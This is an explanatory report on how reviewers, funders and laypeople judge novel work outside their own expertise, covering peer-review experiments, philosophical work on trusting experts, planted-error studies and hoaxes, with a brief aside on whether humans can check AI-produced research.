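# Judging novel work outside one's own expertise

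## What it means to judge work outside one's field

Science and public life depend on people who judge work they did not do and often could not have done. Editors choose among manuscripts, funders choose among proposals, and ordinary readers decide whether to believe answers they cannot check. This report calls anyone who judges such work an evaluator. A domain expert is an evaluator who works in the specific subject being judged. An outsider lacks expertise in that subject but may be an expert in another. A lay judge is an outsider with no professional training in the field or one near it. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and statisticians have studied how well such people judge. More recently, computer scientists who need humans to check the answers of AI systems have studied this too.

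A medical school might ask one of its kidney specialists to read a six-page proposal on thyroid disease and score its likely impact from 1 to 10. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, gave 142 medical researchers much the same task in a randomised grant experiment. The kidney specialist can recognise a sound control group and follow most of the vocabulary. But she may not know which laboratory test thyroid researchers gave up on five years ago, or whether somebody has already tried the central idea and dropped it.

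Her one number has to cover two jobs, finding errors and recognising merit. A single flaw is enough to establish an error, and she can point to it and let others check. Almost anyone can spot some flaws, such as a total that does not add up, while others, such as the abandoned test, take local knowledge. To recognise merit, she has to compare the work with what already exists and forecast what will come of it, and she can't point to a line on the page that settles either. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, the economist Boudreau (2026) reviewed 52 published experiments on peer review and concluded that the process filters out unacceptable work more reliably than it ranks the better submissions.

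According to *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a journal editor may ask experts, who are usually not on the staff, to assess a manuscript. The editor then makes the decision and can overrule them. *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes how the agency's grant panels work. At least three assigned reviewers write critiques and give first scores. The panel discusses roughly the better half of the applications, and every member, assigned or not, then enters a score that goes into the average.

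Many of the people who vote on an application have not written a critique of it and may work on a different subject. The volume of applications adds to the strain. NIH reviewed a record 33,640 applications for its May 2026 funding round and expected substantially more for January 2027, according to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). Most panels now discuss only 30–35% of applications. An application in the middle third can still be funded without discussion, based on a file with critiques from three people, so the decision depends heavily on how well those three know the subject.

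### Distance, novelty and specialisation

The kidney specialist might find the thyroid proposal hard to judge because it is far from her own field, or because it is new to everybody. Intellectual distance is how little an evaluator's knowledge overlaps with the content of a work. It depends on both the judge and the work, so the same proposal may be very close to a colleague's expertise. Novelty is how far a work departs from everything already published, whoever is judging it. A routine thyroid study is distant from the kidney specialist without being novel, while a wild idea about kidneys can be extremely novel and still fall well within her field.

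This kind of distance is normal even within a discipline, and the standard explanation is that knowledge grows faster than researchers can learn it. Jones (2005), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, models knowledge as a circle of subjects, each with the same depth D. A researcher who masters a breadth b of the circle has to learn b × D. If depth doubles but researchers can learn only half as much again, the breadth each one masters falls to three quarters of its earlier level. In patent records, Jones found that inventors were starting 0.6 years later per decade, which suggests longer training. Despite this, a measure of their specialisation rose by 6% per decade, and the size of US teams rose by 17%.

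Language probably widens the gap. *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas* (Berkes and Gaetani, 2026) traces biomedical concepts that first appeared between 1980 and 2009. Over that period, the authors who introduced new concepts became more specialised and their abstracts used fewer common words. Concepts from 2009 also spread about half a standard deviation less broadly than those from 1980. Berkes and Gaetani explain this with a model in which comprehension falls as the reader's field gets further away, and falls faster for ideas that build on many layers of earlier work. Their evidence is about who adopts an idea, though, and a scientist may judge a paper quite well without having any use for it.

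More recent data complicate the claim that individual researchers are becoming ever more specialized. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, sampled 47,959 articles from six fields and reconstructed the earlier publications of some of their authors. Between 2010 and 2022, teams grew by about 37% and the topics within a single paper became slightly more closely related, but the breadth of established researchers hardly changed. Perhaps the narrowing had slowed by then, or perhaps the measure is too coarse to detect it. Either way, a reviewer still has to judge alone a paper that increasingly comes from several people, each of whom may have brought different expertise.

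A single discipline can contain many specialties. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) sorted papers from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, into 219 topics whose groups of reviewers only partly overlap. The papers covered 2021 to 2026, when submissions rose from 2,978 to 18,790. A specialist in robot manipulation may be an outsider to a paper on graph networks, even though both topics belong to machine learning.

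### Measuring distance from texts

To study distance, researchers need a number for it, and they usually get one from publications. Boudreau and colleagues used Medical Subject Headings, a fixed vocabulary of 26,579 terms with which librarians index medical articles. Each proposal became a long list of ones and zeros, a one for every term that applied. Each evaluator became a list of counts, showing how many of her papers carried each term. The comparison between the two lists is the cosine of the angle between them:

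similarity = (sum of the products of matching entries) ÷ (length of one list × length of the other)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and distance can be taken as 1 minus the similarity.

Suppose a reviewer has written three papers on kidney disease, four on hormones and none on imaging, which gives (3, 4, 0), and a proposal deals with hormones and imaging, which gives (0, 1, 1). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 3×0 + 4×1 + 0×1 = 4. The reviewer's list has length √(9 + 16) = 5, and the proposal's has length √2, or about 1.41. Similarity is therefore 4 ÷ (5 × 1.41) = 0.57, and distance is 0.43. A distance of 0 means the same topics in the same proportions, and a distance of 1 means no topics in common.

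The measure is crude. A reviewer with ten times as many papers in the same proportions, (30, 40, 0), comes out just as far away, because the cosine depends on the mix of topics and ignores the amount of experience. It also doesn't account for the fact that two differently named topics may use nearly the same methods. Berkes and Gaetani, who measured the distance between papers, partly addressed this with embeddings, in which a language model turns each abstract into 3,072 numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together even when their wording differs. None of these methods can measure what a scientist knows but has never published.

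Novelty is calculated differently because it doesn't depend on who is judging. Boudreau and colleagues measured the fraction of all pairs of subject headings in a proposal that had never appeared together in the indexed medical literature. A proposal with 12 headings has 66 pairs, so if 6 are new, the raw figure is about 9%. This measure captures unusual combinations but would miss a startling claim about two things that researchers have studied together for decades.

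### What goes into a score

A simple model of judgement separates the ways in which a score can go wrong:

score = true quality + lean + random error

Lean is a systematic tendency to score too high or too low, whatever the quality of the work. Random error is the part of a score that would change with another reviewer or on another day. Discrimination is the ability to score better work above worse work, and in this model random error is what weakens it.

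Suppose two proposals have true qualities of 7 and 5. A harsh judge with a lean of −2 and no random error gives them 5 and 3. Both scores are wrong and the order is perfect. A second judge has no lean at all, but her random error has a standard deviation of 3 points. Over many proposals her average is exactly right, yet if her errors follow the usual bell curve she puts this pair in the correct order only about 68% of the time, where a coin would manage 50%. Cut her error to 1 point and the figure rises to 92%. (The model does leave out one familiar type, the judge who gives everything a 6. That judge may show neither lean on average nor random error, and still cannot tell good work from bad.)

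Averaging judges' scores reduces random error but not a lean that all the judges share. Four judges like the second one, scoring independently, would order the pair correctly about 83% of the time. Leans that differ between judges do no harm when everyone scores the same works, but they become a serious problem when different people score different works, as happens at any large conference. At ICLR, Xu and colleagues found that among papers with an average score of about 5.0, the five most favoured topics had an acceptance rate of 52.6% and the five least favoured 6.6%. Those are the extremes, and the typical gap between two topics in 2026 was about 6 percentage points. Reviewers in some topics may be stricter, or the people making the final decisions may have known things that the scores left out, but the data don't show which explanation is right.

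A model of peer review can treat a reviewer's distance from the subject as a source of random error or of bias. *PeerReview4All* (2018), a paper on how conferences should assign reviewers, assumes that random error grows as the match between reviewer and paper gets worse, which is reasonable because nobody is equally competent across a whole conference. It leaves out bias for simplicity. But distance might affect bias instead, for instance if a specialist notices more of a proposal's defects than an outsider does while both see its promise equally well.

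The common complaint that outsiders cannot judge a field's work combines several claims. One is that judges from distant fields score work more harshly, or more kindly, than experts do. Another is that they are less accurate, meaning worse at telling stronger work from weaker. Evidence for either of these claims is not evidence for the other. A third claim is that judges mark down highly novel work, which could be true even of those whose expertise is closest to it.

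Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, fitted a model of this form to about 6,000 scores from NeurIPS 2014, a machine-learning conference whose programme they had chaired. The estimated variance was 1.28 for the quality that reviewers agreed on, 0.24 for each reviewer's general strictness or generosity, and 1.27 for a reviewer's individual opinion of a particular paper. Differences in strictness were thus fairly small, and about half of the remaining variance was individual opinion. Cortes and Lawrence do not treat that half as mere error, since it may reflect different expertise or a different perspective. The 1.28 measures whatever reviewers agree on, so a mistake they all make also counts as quality.

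### Standing in for the truth

Scores alone cannot show whether judges are right. That requires ground truth, an independent standard for marking a judgement right or wrong, which is rarely available when research is new. Reviewers seldom rerun an experiment, as Boudreau notes, and the importance of the work depends on what happens later. Researchers therefore use substitutes for ground truth.

The most exact method is to plant known errors in a manuscript and count how many the reviewers report. A planted error may be easier or harder to see than one that arose during the work itself, and Boudreau advises caution in reading such results. The method also tests only half of a reviewer's job, finding flaws, because nobody has worked out how to plant merits for reviewers to recognize.

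Later citations cover the other half, at least in principle. They are plentiful and easy to count, but they measure attention from other academics, and Cortes and Lawrence point out that they miss uptake in industry and public policy. Acceptance can itself bring a paper readers, so citations may partly reflect the decision they are being used to check. Cortes and Lawrence's own result shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. Among 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had essentially no correlation with citations seven years later (0.05), but there was a correlation among the rejected papers they could trace. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at recognising good ones. It is just as possible that citations are a bad measure of what makes one good paper better than another.

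Replication, in which other scientists repeat a study, tests more directly whether a claim is true. It is slow and expensive, so scientists replicate few studies, and a failure can mean that the second team did something differently. Even a clear success doesn't show whether the finding was worth having.

Expert consensus is often the only standard available, but Cortes and Lawrence warn that "consistency does not imply correctness." Their example is two committees that agree perfectly because both choose papers by the number of references. Experts may also agree on little. When two separate NeurIPS committees judged the same 166 submissions in 2014, one accepted 43 and the other 44, with only 22 in common. For highly novel work, the standard is close to circular, because the work may dispute the settled opinion of experts.

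Computer checking is the strictest standard where it applies. In formal verification, a program confirms that every step of a proof follows from stated rules, so the result doesn't depend on the reader's expertise. This works only for claims that can be written in a formal language, which excludes the thyroid proposal and most of empirical science. A person must still confirm that the formal statement means what the author says it means, and the check does not show whether a theorem is important or trivial.

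## Arguments about what an outsider can judge

Most evaluators have no formal proof or later replication to consult, so they rely partly on what other people tell them. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that nobody who knows much can avoid this. A philosopher himself, he lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because its carburetor needs rebuilding. He could look into any one of these beliefs, but he doesn't have time to look into them all. He doubts he could look into relativity even if he had the time, because he struggled with first-year calculus.

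Hardwig considers a case in which A has good reasons to believe a claim, and B has good reasons to believe that A has them. He counts B's belief in the claim as rational even if B cannot repeat A's inquiry, assess its quality or even understand it. But he holds that B's reasons only concern A's competence and are not evidence for the claim. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi agrees with Hardwig about how much experts depend on one another but holds that B's reasons are evidence for the claim. Almassi's view seems more natural if experts are right more often than chance, since their word then gives B evidence about the world.

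Hardwig allows laypeople to raise objections, even devastating ones, but he thinks only someone with the expert's training can tell whether an objection is any good. Under his formula, if the thyroid researchers dismiss the kidney specialist's objection to the thyroid proposal, she may have to accept that it fails although it still looks sound to her. He makes an exception for evidence of bias or bad faith, which an outsider may rightly hold against an expert. On a grant panel, though, the specialist's score goes into the average whether or not her objection was a good one.

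Domain experts also take a great deal on trust. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team went through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how the team got a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require.

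### Choosing between experts who disagree

Deference gives no guidance when experts disagree. Hardwig thought a layperson must then suspend belief or choose on an admittedly nonrational basis, unless there is some way to rank the experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, looked for a rational way to choose. His outsider hears two supposed experts contradict each other and has no opinion in the field that he trusts enough to decide between them. A juror with two conflicting eyewitnesses is in a similar position, but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that might similarly help an outsider judge intellectual experts.

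An outsider choosing between two experts can compare their arguments. Much of what the experts say will be esoteric, Goldman's word for statements whose truth an outsider can't determine, and the outsider will also struggle to tell how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. But the outsider can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman takes this as some evidence of greater expertise. Debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do, is based on the same hope that the judge can learn from how the two sides answer each other. However, practice at arguing can also make someone look like the better expert, just as coaching can make a witness quick and smooth. Fluency, reputation and agreement among experts are all indirect signs, meaning evidence of quality other than the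 content itself.

The outsider can also ask what other experts think of the disputed claim or of the two people arguing over it. Goldman treats these as separate kinds of evidence and counts credentials as the second kind, since a degree or licence shows that established members of a field were satisfied with someone's training. Credentials are only as reliable as the field that awards them, and Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health professions had many credentials but doubtful expertise.

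Information about experts' financial interests is often easier to find. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug company sponsors. The gap justifies some suspicion, though companies may also have chosen to sponsor studies of the drugs most likely to do well. This kind of evidence doesn't help when both experts have something to gain. An outsider is also unlikely to detect a bias that a whole field shares, such as overstating its results to attract funding.

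Goldman has most faith in track records. In the year 2000, hardly anyone could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check by looking up. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, an outsider can conclude that this person knows something, without learning any astronomy. The outsider can then place some trust in people whom proven experts train or recommend. But outsiders can seldom get the record. A juror can't investigate how often an expert witness has been right. A funder can look up what an applicant has achieved, but a good record doesn't show that the applicant's latest idea is good.

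### What agreement is worth

Counting the experts on each side looks like the easiest method of all. Suppose an outsider starts with even odds on a yes-or-no claim, and each expert is right 70% of the time whichever answer is true. By Bayes's rule, an expert's endorsement multiplies the odds by the chance of hearing it if the claim is true, divided by the chance of hearing it if the claim is false:

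0.7 ÷ 0.3 = 2.33

One endorsement turns even odds into 2.33 to 1, a probability of 70%. Endorsements from three experts who form their opinions independently multiply the odds by 2.33 three times, which gives about 12.7 to 1, or 93%. But if two of the three copy the first, they would have endorsed the claim whether or not it was true, so their endorsements leave the probability at 70%.

Real experts usually fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose the other two experts each copy the first expert half the time and otherwise judge for themselves. Each is 85% likely to agree with the first expert when the first is right and 65% likely to agree when the first is wrong. Each of their endorsements therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.31, and the probability comes to about 80%.

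Goldman used the same rule to prove that a second opinion adds evidence only if its holder is more likely to agree with the first expert when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Someone who agrees with a colleague 80% of the time, whether or not the colleague is right, adds no evidence, even though they sometimes disagree. A minority can therefore outweigh a majority. With the numbers above, an outsider should be 70% confident that two independent experts are right when ten others, all repeating a single source, disagree with them.

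The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that outsiders could assume experts had formed their opinions independently unless they had a reason to doubt it. Goldman thought this unsafe, because people who work in the same field have very often learned from the same third parties. An outsider rarely knows enough about a field's teachers and factions to judge how much to discount the experts' agreement. An editor who receives three matching reports faces a milder version of this problem if the reviewers all had the same training.

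### Public signs of trustworthiness

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more hopeful. She thinks people with a high school education and access to the web can assess scientific claims well enough for a democracy to base policy on them, if they judge the people making the claims by their expertise, their honesty and how they respond to criticism. She ranks expertise from laypeople up to the leaders of a field. Scientists from other fields rank fairly low, but those with useful collateral knowledge, such as a statistician judging how others have used statistics, rank a little higher.

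An outsider needs little technical knowledge to judge how people respond to criticism. Anderson imagines a man who rejects evolution on the grounds that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils that leads from a four-legged animal to modern whales, and the man just repeats that there are no transitional fossils. Anderson calls this dialogic irrationality, and a listener can recognise it without knowing anything about whales. She also shows that this test is easy to pass. If the man had answered that two of the fossils were reptiles, he would have been wrong, but a listener could no longer fault him for failing to reply.

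Anderson tested her criteria on climate change, relying mostly on Wikipedia and the pages it links to. One survey she found there reported that 97% of climatologists who actively published on climate change thought human activity contributed significantly to warming. A petition on the other side claimed 31,072 signers, but only about 1,400 of them claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject. Anderson does not say that people actually make such checks. In a 2010 poll, only half of Americans believed that most scientists thought the planet was warming.

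She suggests this is partly because people's values affect whom they recognise as an expert. In one experiment she describes, participants saw highly qualified scientists who called global warming a serious risk. Of the participants with egalitarian and communitarian values, 89% accepted these scientists as trustworthy and knowledgeable, compared with 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values.

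Reviewers and funders face a more basic difficulty, because Anderson's method works best on settled questions. She advises laypeople to suspend judgement until experts reach a consensus. That is reasonable advice for a voter, but a funder with a deadline can't follow it. Experts have usually had no time to agree on new research, and the funder's decision may determine whether anyone ever tests the idea.

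Outsiders may have very little basis for judging work in some entire fields. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen asks what happens when outsiders cannot assess the track records Goldman describes. Anyone can tell whether a mechanic has fixed a car, but hardly anyone outside number theory can tell a good proof from nonsense, and the same is true of results in particle physics. Outsiders can
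 still check particle physics indirectly, because nuclear engineers rely on the physicists and everybody can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it has no test that outsiders can assess and no link to a field that has one. Morality and aesthetics are the most likely examples.

Nguyen thinks expert advice can still help on a cognitive island, a field where it takes expertise to recognise an expert. A person with some competence can recognise an adviser who regularly gives better arguments than her own. But she has to use her own judgement to choose the adviser, and if that judgement is bad enough, she will choose people who make it worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can trap careful, honest people. Because people choose experts using their own judgement, two people with different starting views will also pick different experts,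 so they cannot settle their dispute by asking one.

Nguyen's argument also limits the usefulness of Anderson's ladder, though Nguyen does not discuss Anderson. Publications, citations and prizes mostly record what the members of a field think of one another, so they help only an outsider who already has grounds to trust the field. In an example Nguyen takes from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, a university dean cannot judge job candidates outside her own discipline and has to depend on the department, and even the department often just counts peer-reviewed papers. Most of empirical science is not an island, because outsiders can see that patients recover and planes stay in the air. But for its evaluators, a proposal whose results are ten years away is much like an island until the results come in.

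### Experts in someone else's field

Reviewers are usually experts in something, and this can itself be a problem. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) uses the title phrase to mean judging matters outside one's field of expertise, and argues that people should be more modest once they see how common it is. Ballantyne and Dunning (2018), in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, give the example of Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who championed the health benefits of vitamin C although medical experts denied them. Unlike Pauling, the kidney specialist trespasses because someone asked her to.

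Some questions are hard to answer without trespassing because they span several fields. *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Ballantyne's paper, gives the example of moving America's electricity grids to renewable energy, which requires infrastructure engineering, climatology and other fields. An engineer could judge how to do it better than a layperson could, but would still be trespassing on part of the question. The remedy is for experts from the various fields to work together, which reviewers don't do when they write their reports alone.

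An outsider can also find some faults without trespassing. Ballantyne notes that Socrates could draw out contradictions in what people said, which may not require knowledge of their subject. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think trespassers with relevant skills and evidence have a good defence more often than most philosophers have allowed, but only if they know how and to whom to defer. A statistician reviewing a drug trial, for example, might criticise the analysis firmly and take the pharmacologists' view of the dose very seriously.

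*Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* makes a much stronger claim, that expertise in one field can make people worse than novices in a neighbouring one. Mars (2026) describes an expert who meets a problem that resembles those of her own field in vocabulary and form but has different causes. Familiar patterns come to mind at once and feel as reliable as they do in her own field, so she doesn't feel the uncertainty that would make her stop and check. A novice, who lacks these patterns, may be more cautious. Mars expects the effect to be strongest when the two fields share vocabulary, when people must judge quickly, and when they find out only much later whether they were right.

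Much peer review meets those conditions. The kidney specialist, for instance, might reject a dose because it would harm her own patients, without realising that thyroid patients tolerate it. But Mars presents no new data, so the account remains a hypothesis. An experiment could test it by giving the same problems to experts from a neighbouring field and to complete novices. The theory also leaves open which way the errors would go, since an expert who misapplies a familiar pattern could just as easily be too impressed by a proposal as too critical of it.

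Some outsiders learn a field well enough to speak its language fluently, though they cannot do its work themselves. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call this interactional expertise. Collins had spent about three decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space-time. In 2006 he, Evans and colleagues reported a test of how well he could pass for one of these physicists. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions, and Collins and another physicist from the field each wrote answers. Nine researchers in the field then read both sets and tried to identify the real physicist. Seven could not decide, and two chose Collins.

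This is a striking result for a sociologist, and it suggests that people can learn a lot of physics from conversation. But the test involved one unusual man and nine judges. Collins answered questions about a field's existing knowledge, which is different from deciding whether a new proposal will work. He also had decades to learn the field, while a reviewer may have two weeks and a manuscript. The result should worry anyone who relies on fluency as an indirect sign of ability, because the judges were experts in the field and could not tell from the answers which of the two people could do the physics.

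### Is checking easier than producing?

Outsiders have an apparent advantage because somebody else has already done the work, and checking it can be easier than doing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes a while, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 × 97 does. Checking a proof is similar if its author has written out every step, which is why computers can do it. Goldman's argument about track records depends on a practical version of the same idea, in which someone who doesn't know how to repair an air conditioner can tell afterwards that it is running again.

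In cases like these, the person checking knows beforehand what success would look like and can see everything that matters. Research is often different. Readers of the particle physics paper could not have discovered from its three and a half pages that somebody had misread a photograph. Even when a paper contains the whole argument, establishing that it has no errors takes far longer than pointing to one. If one of an argument's hundred steps is wrong and a reviewer has time to check twenty at random, she has a one in five chance of finding it.

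Omissions are harder to find because there is nothing on the page to check. According to Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, a factor that analysts leave out of a model doesn't widen the model's error bars. Fauriat's first example is the space shuttle Challenger, where the engineering analysis did not take enough account of how cold weather affects rubber seals. Rechecking the calculations would not have revealed this. A reviewer would have had to think of the temperature herself, which would have meant doing part of the original work. Fauriat also argues that new considerations have to come from outside the existing frame, for instance from somebody with a different vantage point. If so, an outsider might occasionally see an omission that every domain expert has missed, though this is an argument from principle and Fauriat doesn't count how often it happens.

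The choice of problem may be the hardest thing to check. A study can be free of errors and still answer a question that nobody needed answered. To see that, an evaluator has to come up with other projects the same people could have taken on and compare the study with them.

AI safety researchers have argued over how well people can judge work they could not have produced, because some of them hope that AI systems will produce research for humans to check. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, maintained in 2022 that evaluating research is usually much easier than producing it, so people could benefit from ideas they would never have had themselves. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, disagreed in a December 2022 post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He traced the common intuition that checking is easier to a class of problems called NP.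 These are roughly the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so they prove little about other problems. As a counterexample, he pointed out that anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether any given program will stop.

The counterexample is sound, but it assumes that the program comes without an explanation. A programmer who wants others to check her work can write a simple program and attach a proof that it stops. Scientists also try to present their work so that others can follow it, which supports Christiano's view. This effort helps less when the author doesn't know why a result holds or has a reason to hide a weakness.

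Christiano and Wentworth also disagreed about portable air conditioners. A model with a single hose blows air from the room out of the window, and warm air leaks into the house to replace it. Wentworth considered this a basic defect that buyers overlook because they can feel cold air coming out of the machine. Christiano thought the defect was much less serious, and so had a better opinion of the buyers. Both could accept Goldman's point about repairs, since any buyer can tell that the machine is on. But comparing how well two designs cool a house requires measurements, which most buyers never take. Reviewers who have to rank sound proposals are in a similar position.

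Even if Christiano is right about most research, he is comparing how hard it is for the same person to develop an idea and to check it. A thyroid specialist might need an afternoon to check an idea that took a colleague a year to develop. The kidney specialist might need a month for the same check, or might not be able to do it at all. Experiments are needed to measure how much less accurate she is than the thyroid specialist.

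## Tests with planted errors and misleading signs of quality

Medical journals have used planted errors to test their own reviewers several times since the 1990s.

Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, wrote a fake paper for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, which they helped to edit. It described a placebo-controlled trial in which the drug propranolol relieved acute migraine, and it contained 10 major and 13 minor errors. The imaginary researchers never said which patients could enter the trial. They flipped a coin at midnight to decide which treatment to use the next day, so anyone who guessed what one patient had received could guess what every other patient received that day. Their conclusions did not follow from their statistics. The paper went to 262 reviewers, who knew only that the journal would assess them at some point, and 203 sent back reviews.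 Boudreau, who reassessed the study in 2026, reports that the reviews did not mention 68% of the major errors and 75% of the minor ones.

In a study at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took an accepted article on cognitive impairment and mortality in older adults and, with its authors' consent, added eight weaknesses, including inconsistent statistics and a misinterpretation of the findings. They sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a detectable difference to this number.

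In *Peer review*, Martyn (2011) retold the study as a conversation between Socrates and a journal editor. The editor admits that a few reviewers found four or five of the errors and quite a lot found none. HowStuffWorks puts the share who found none at 16%.

Journals usually ask more than one reviewer, which helps. If each reviewer has a 25% chance of reporting any given error, independently of the others, three reviewers will together report 1 − 0.75³ = 58% of the errors. But some errors are much harder to see than others. Suppose each reviewer has a 50% chance of reporting each error in the easier half, and nobody sees the rest. One reviewer still reports 25% of the errors on average, but three together report only 44%.

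A larger *BMJ* trial suggests that errors do differ a lot in this way. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 reviewers three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the major errors. Yet more than 60% of those who rejected a paper had noticed its biased randomisation, a flaw in how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. Reviewers tended to miss errors about the study's context, among others, and knowledge of the subject would presumably help most with those about context.

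### Does training help?

Hardly anyone gets trained to review papers, as Martyn's editor concedes. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports a test of whether training helps. Before the second paper went out, one group of reviewers attended a one-day workshop on critical appraisal, a second received similar materials to study at home, and a third got nothing. The home-study group then found 3.14 of the nine major errors on average and the workshop group 2.96, against 2.13 for the untrained group. About six months later the trained groups were still slightly ahead, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment.

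The training had a more lasting effect on how harshly reviewers judged. On the second paper, 92% of the home-study group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained group, and on the third the figures were 91% and 74%. All the test papers deserved rejection, so a course that simply made people harsher would have produced the same figures. The test needed to include a sound paper to show whether the trained reviewers had become better at telling good work from bad.

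Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and found that training may slightly improve error detection. The evidence on longer training is mixed. Schroter and colleagues cite observational research in which people with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. But *Peer Review*, an overview of journal reviewing, describes a 2007 study by Callaham and Tercier in which no identifiable type of formal training or experience predicted how well reviewers performed.

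### Errors that reviewers leave out

All these counts depend on what reviewers wrote down. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was a reviewer in one of the *BMJ* studies and objected when the journal's former editor, Richard Smith, used the results to argue that peer review doesn't work. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, Greenhalgh recalled telling the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable. She had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if the editors wanted a fuller report, but they never asked. The study would have credited her with three errors at most, although her verdict was right. She was sure that many other reviewers had done the same.

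Smith replied that Greenhalgh had no evidence for this and that, as far as he could remember, she was wrong. She had also accused the journal of treating review as a technical hunt for errors when it should be a matter of interpretation and judgement. Smith pointed out that some of the planted errors were errors of interpretation.

The training trial helps to settle part of this dispute. Schroter and colleagues accept that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject a paper. But reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, and they found fewer errors than reviewers who did recommend it. Under 40% of them mentioned the biased randomisation. The rest might have spotted it and thought it unimportant, but in a randomised trial that would itself be an error of judgement. Greenhalgh's explanation probably accounts for some of the unreported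 errors, but many others were probably real failures.

Boudreau treats the published counts as a lower bound on what reviewers noticed, and argues that a panel can reach the right decision without listing every fault. Only 15 of Baxt's 203 reviewers, or about 7%, recommended accepting the migraine paper. If a journal picked three of them at random and followed the majority, the chance of acceptance would be

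3 × 0.07² × 0.93 + 0.07³ = 0.014

or about 1.4%. An editor who chose the reviewers carefully and read their reports ought to do better still.

This is a fair defence of the journal, but the calculation holds only if the three verdicts are independent. People with the same training may overlook the same things, and if they always agreed, the chance of acceptance would return to 7%. The calculation also counts a request for revision as a vote against the paper, even though a journal might publish the revised version with most of its errors intact. A more basic problem is that Baxt and colleagues had no error-free version for comparison. Reviewers who recommended accepting 7% of all papers, whatever their quality, would have given the same result. Boudreau suggests that the editors could have varied the number of errors, down to none, and checked whether rejections rose with it.

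### Hoaxes

Hoaxes test the final decision, though they usually reveal more about the journal than about anyone's ability to judge. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon sent versions of a fabricated paper about a cancer drug from lichen to 304 open-access journals. The paper lacked basic controls and contradicted itself, and 157 journals accepted it. Houghton (2022, *Keep calm and carry on*) notes that these included journals from established publishers such as Sage and Elsevier. Bohannon concluded that many of the journals had given the paper little or no scrutiny. If so, the result doesn't show how a competent reader would have judged the paper.

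Cobey and colleagues (2020) got a very different result when they resubmitted an article that *Nature* had already published. Of the 308 journals that responded, 94.5% rejected it and four accepted it. Boudreau reads this as a success for the journals, though they may have rejected the article without recognising it.

In the best-known hoax, the physicist Alan Sokal published a deliberately nonsensical article about quantum gravity in *Social Text*, a leading journal of cultural studies, in 1996. The editors had not asked a physicist to review the article. The hoax is good evidence that editors without expertise in physics can accept nonsense about physics, but it is a single case, and the editors may have been judging the article on something other than its physics.

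### Closeness to the subject

The planted-error studies rarely compared domain experts with outsiders, though they could have. Baxt and colleagues sent a paper on migraine to almost every reviewer on their journal's list, and some must have known far more about migraine than others. Boudreau points out that the study did not analyse this variation and that somebody could still do so. Schroter and colleagues tried to remove such variation by choosing trials about medical records and communication, because these topics apply to all areas of health care.

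The choice of errors also makes outsiders look better than they might on a real submission. Most planted errors were ordinary failures of design, analysis or reporting, which a kidney specialist can recognise in a thyroid paper as easily as a thyroid specialist. Boudreau thinks software might now detect many of them. These studies offer little evidence on who would catch a different kind of flaw, such as reliance on a laboratory test the field gave up on five years ago. Trials in which journals add a statistician or librarian to the usual reviewers at least vary expertise on purpose.

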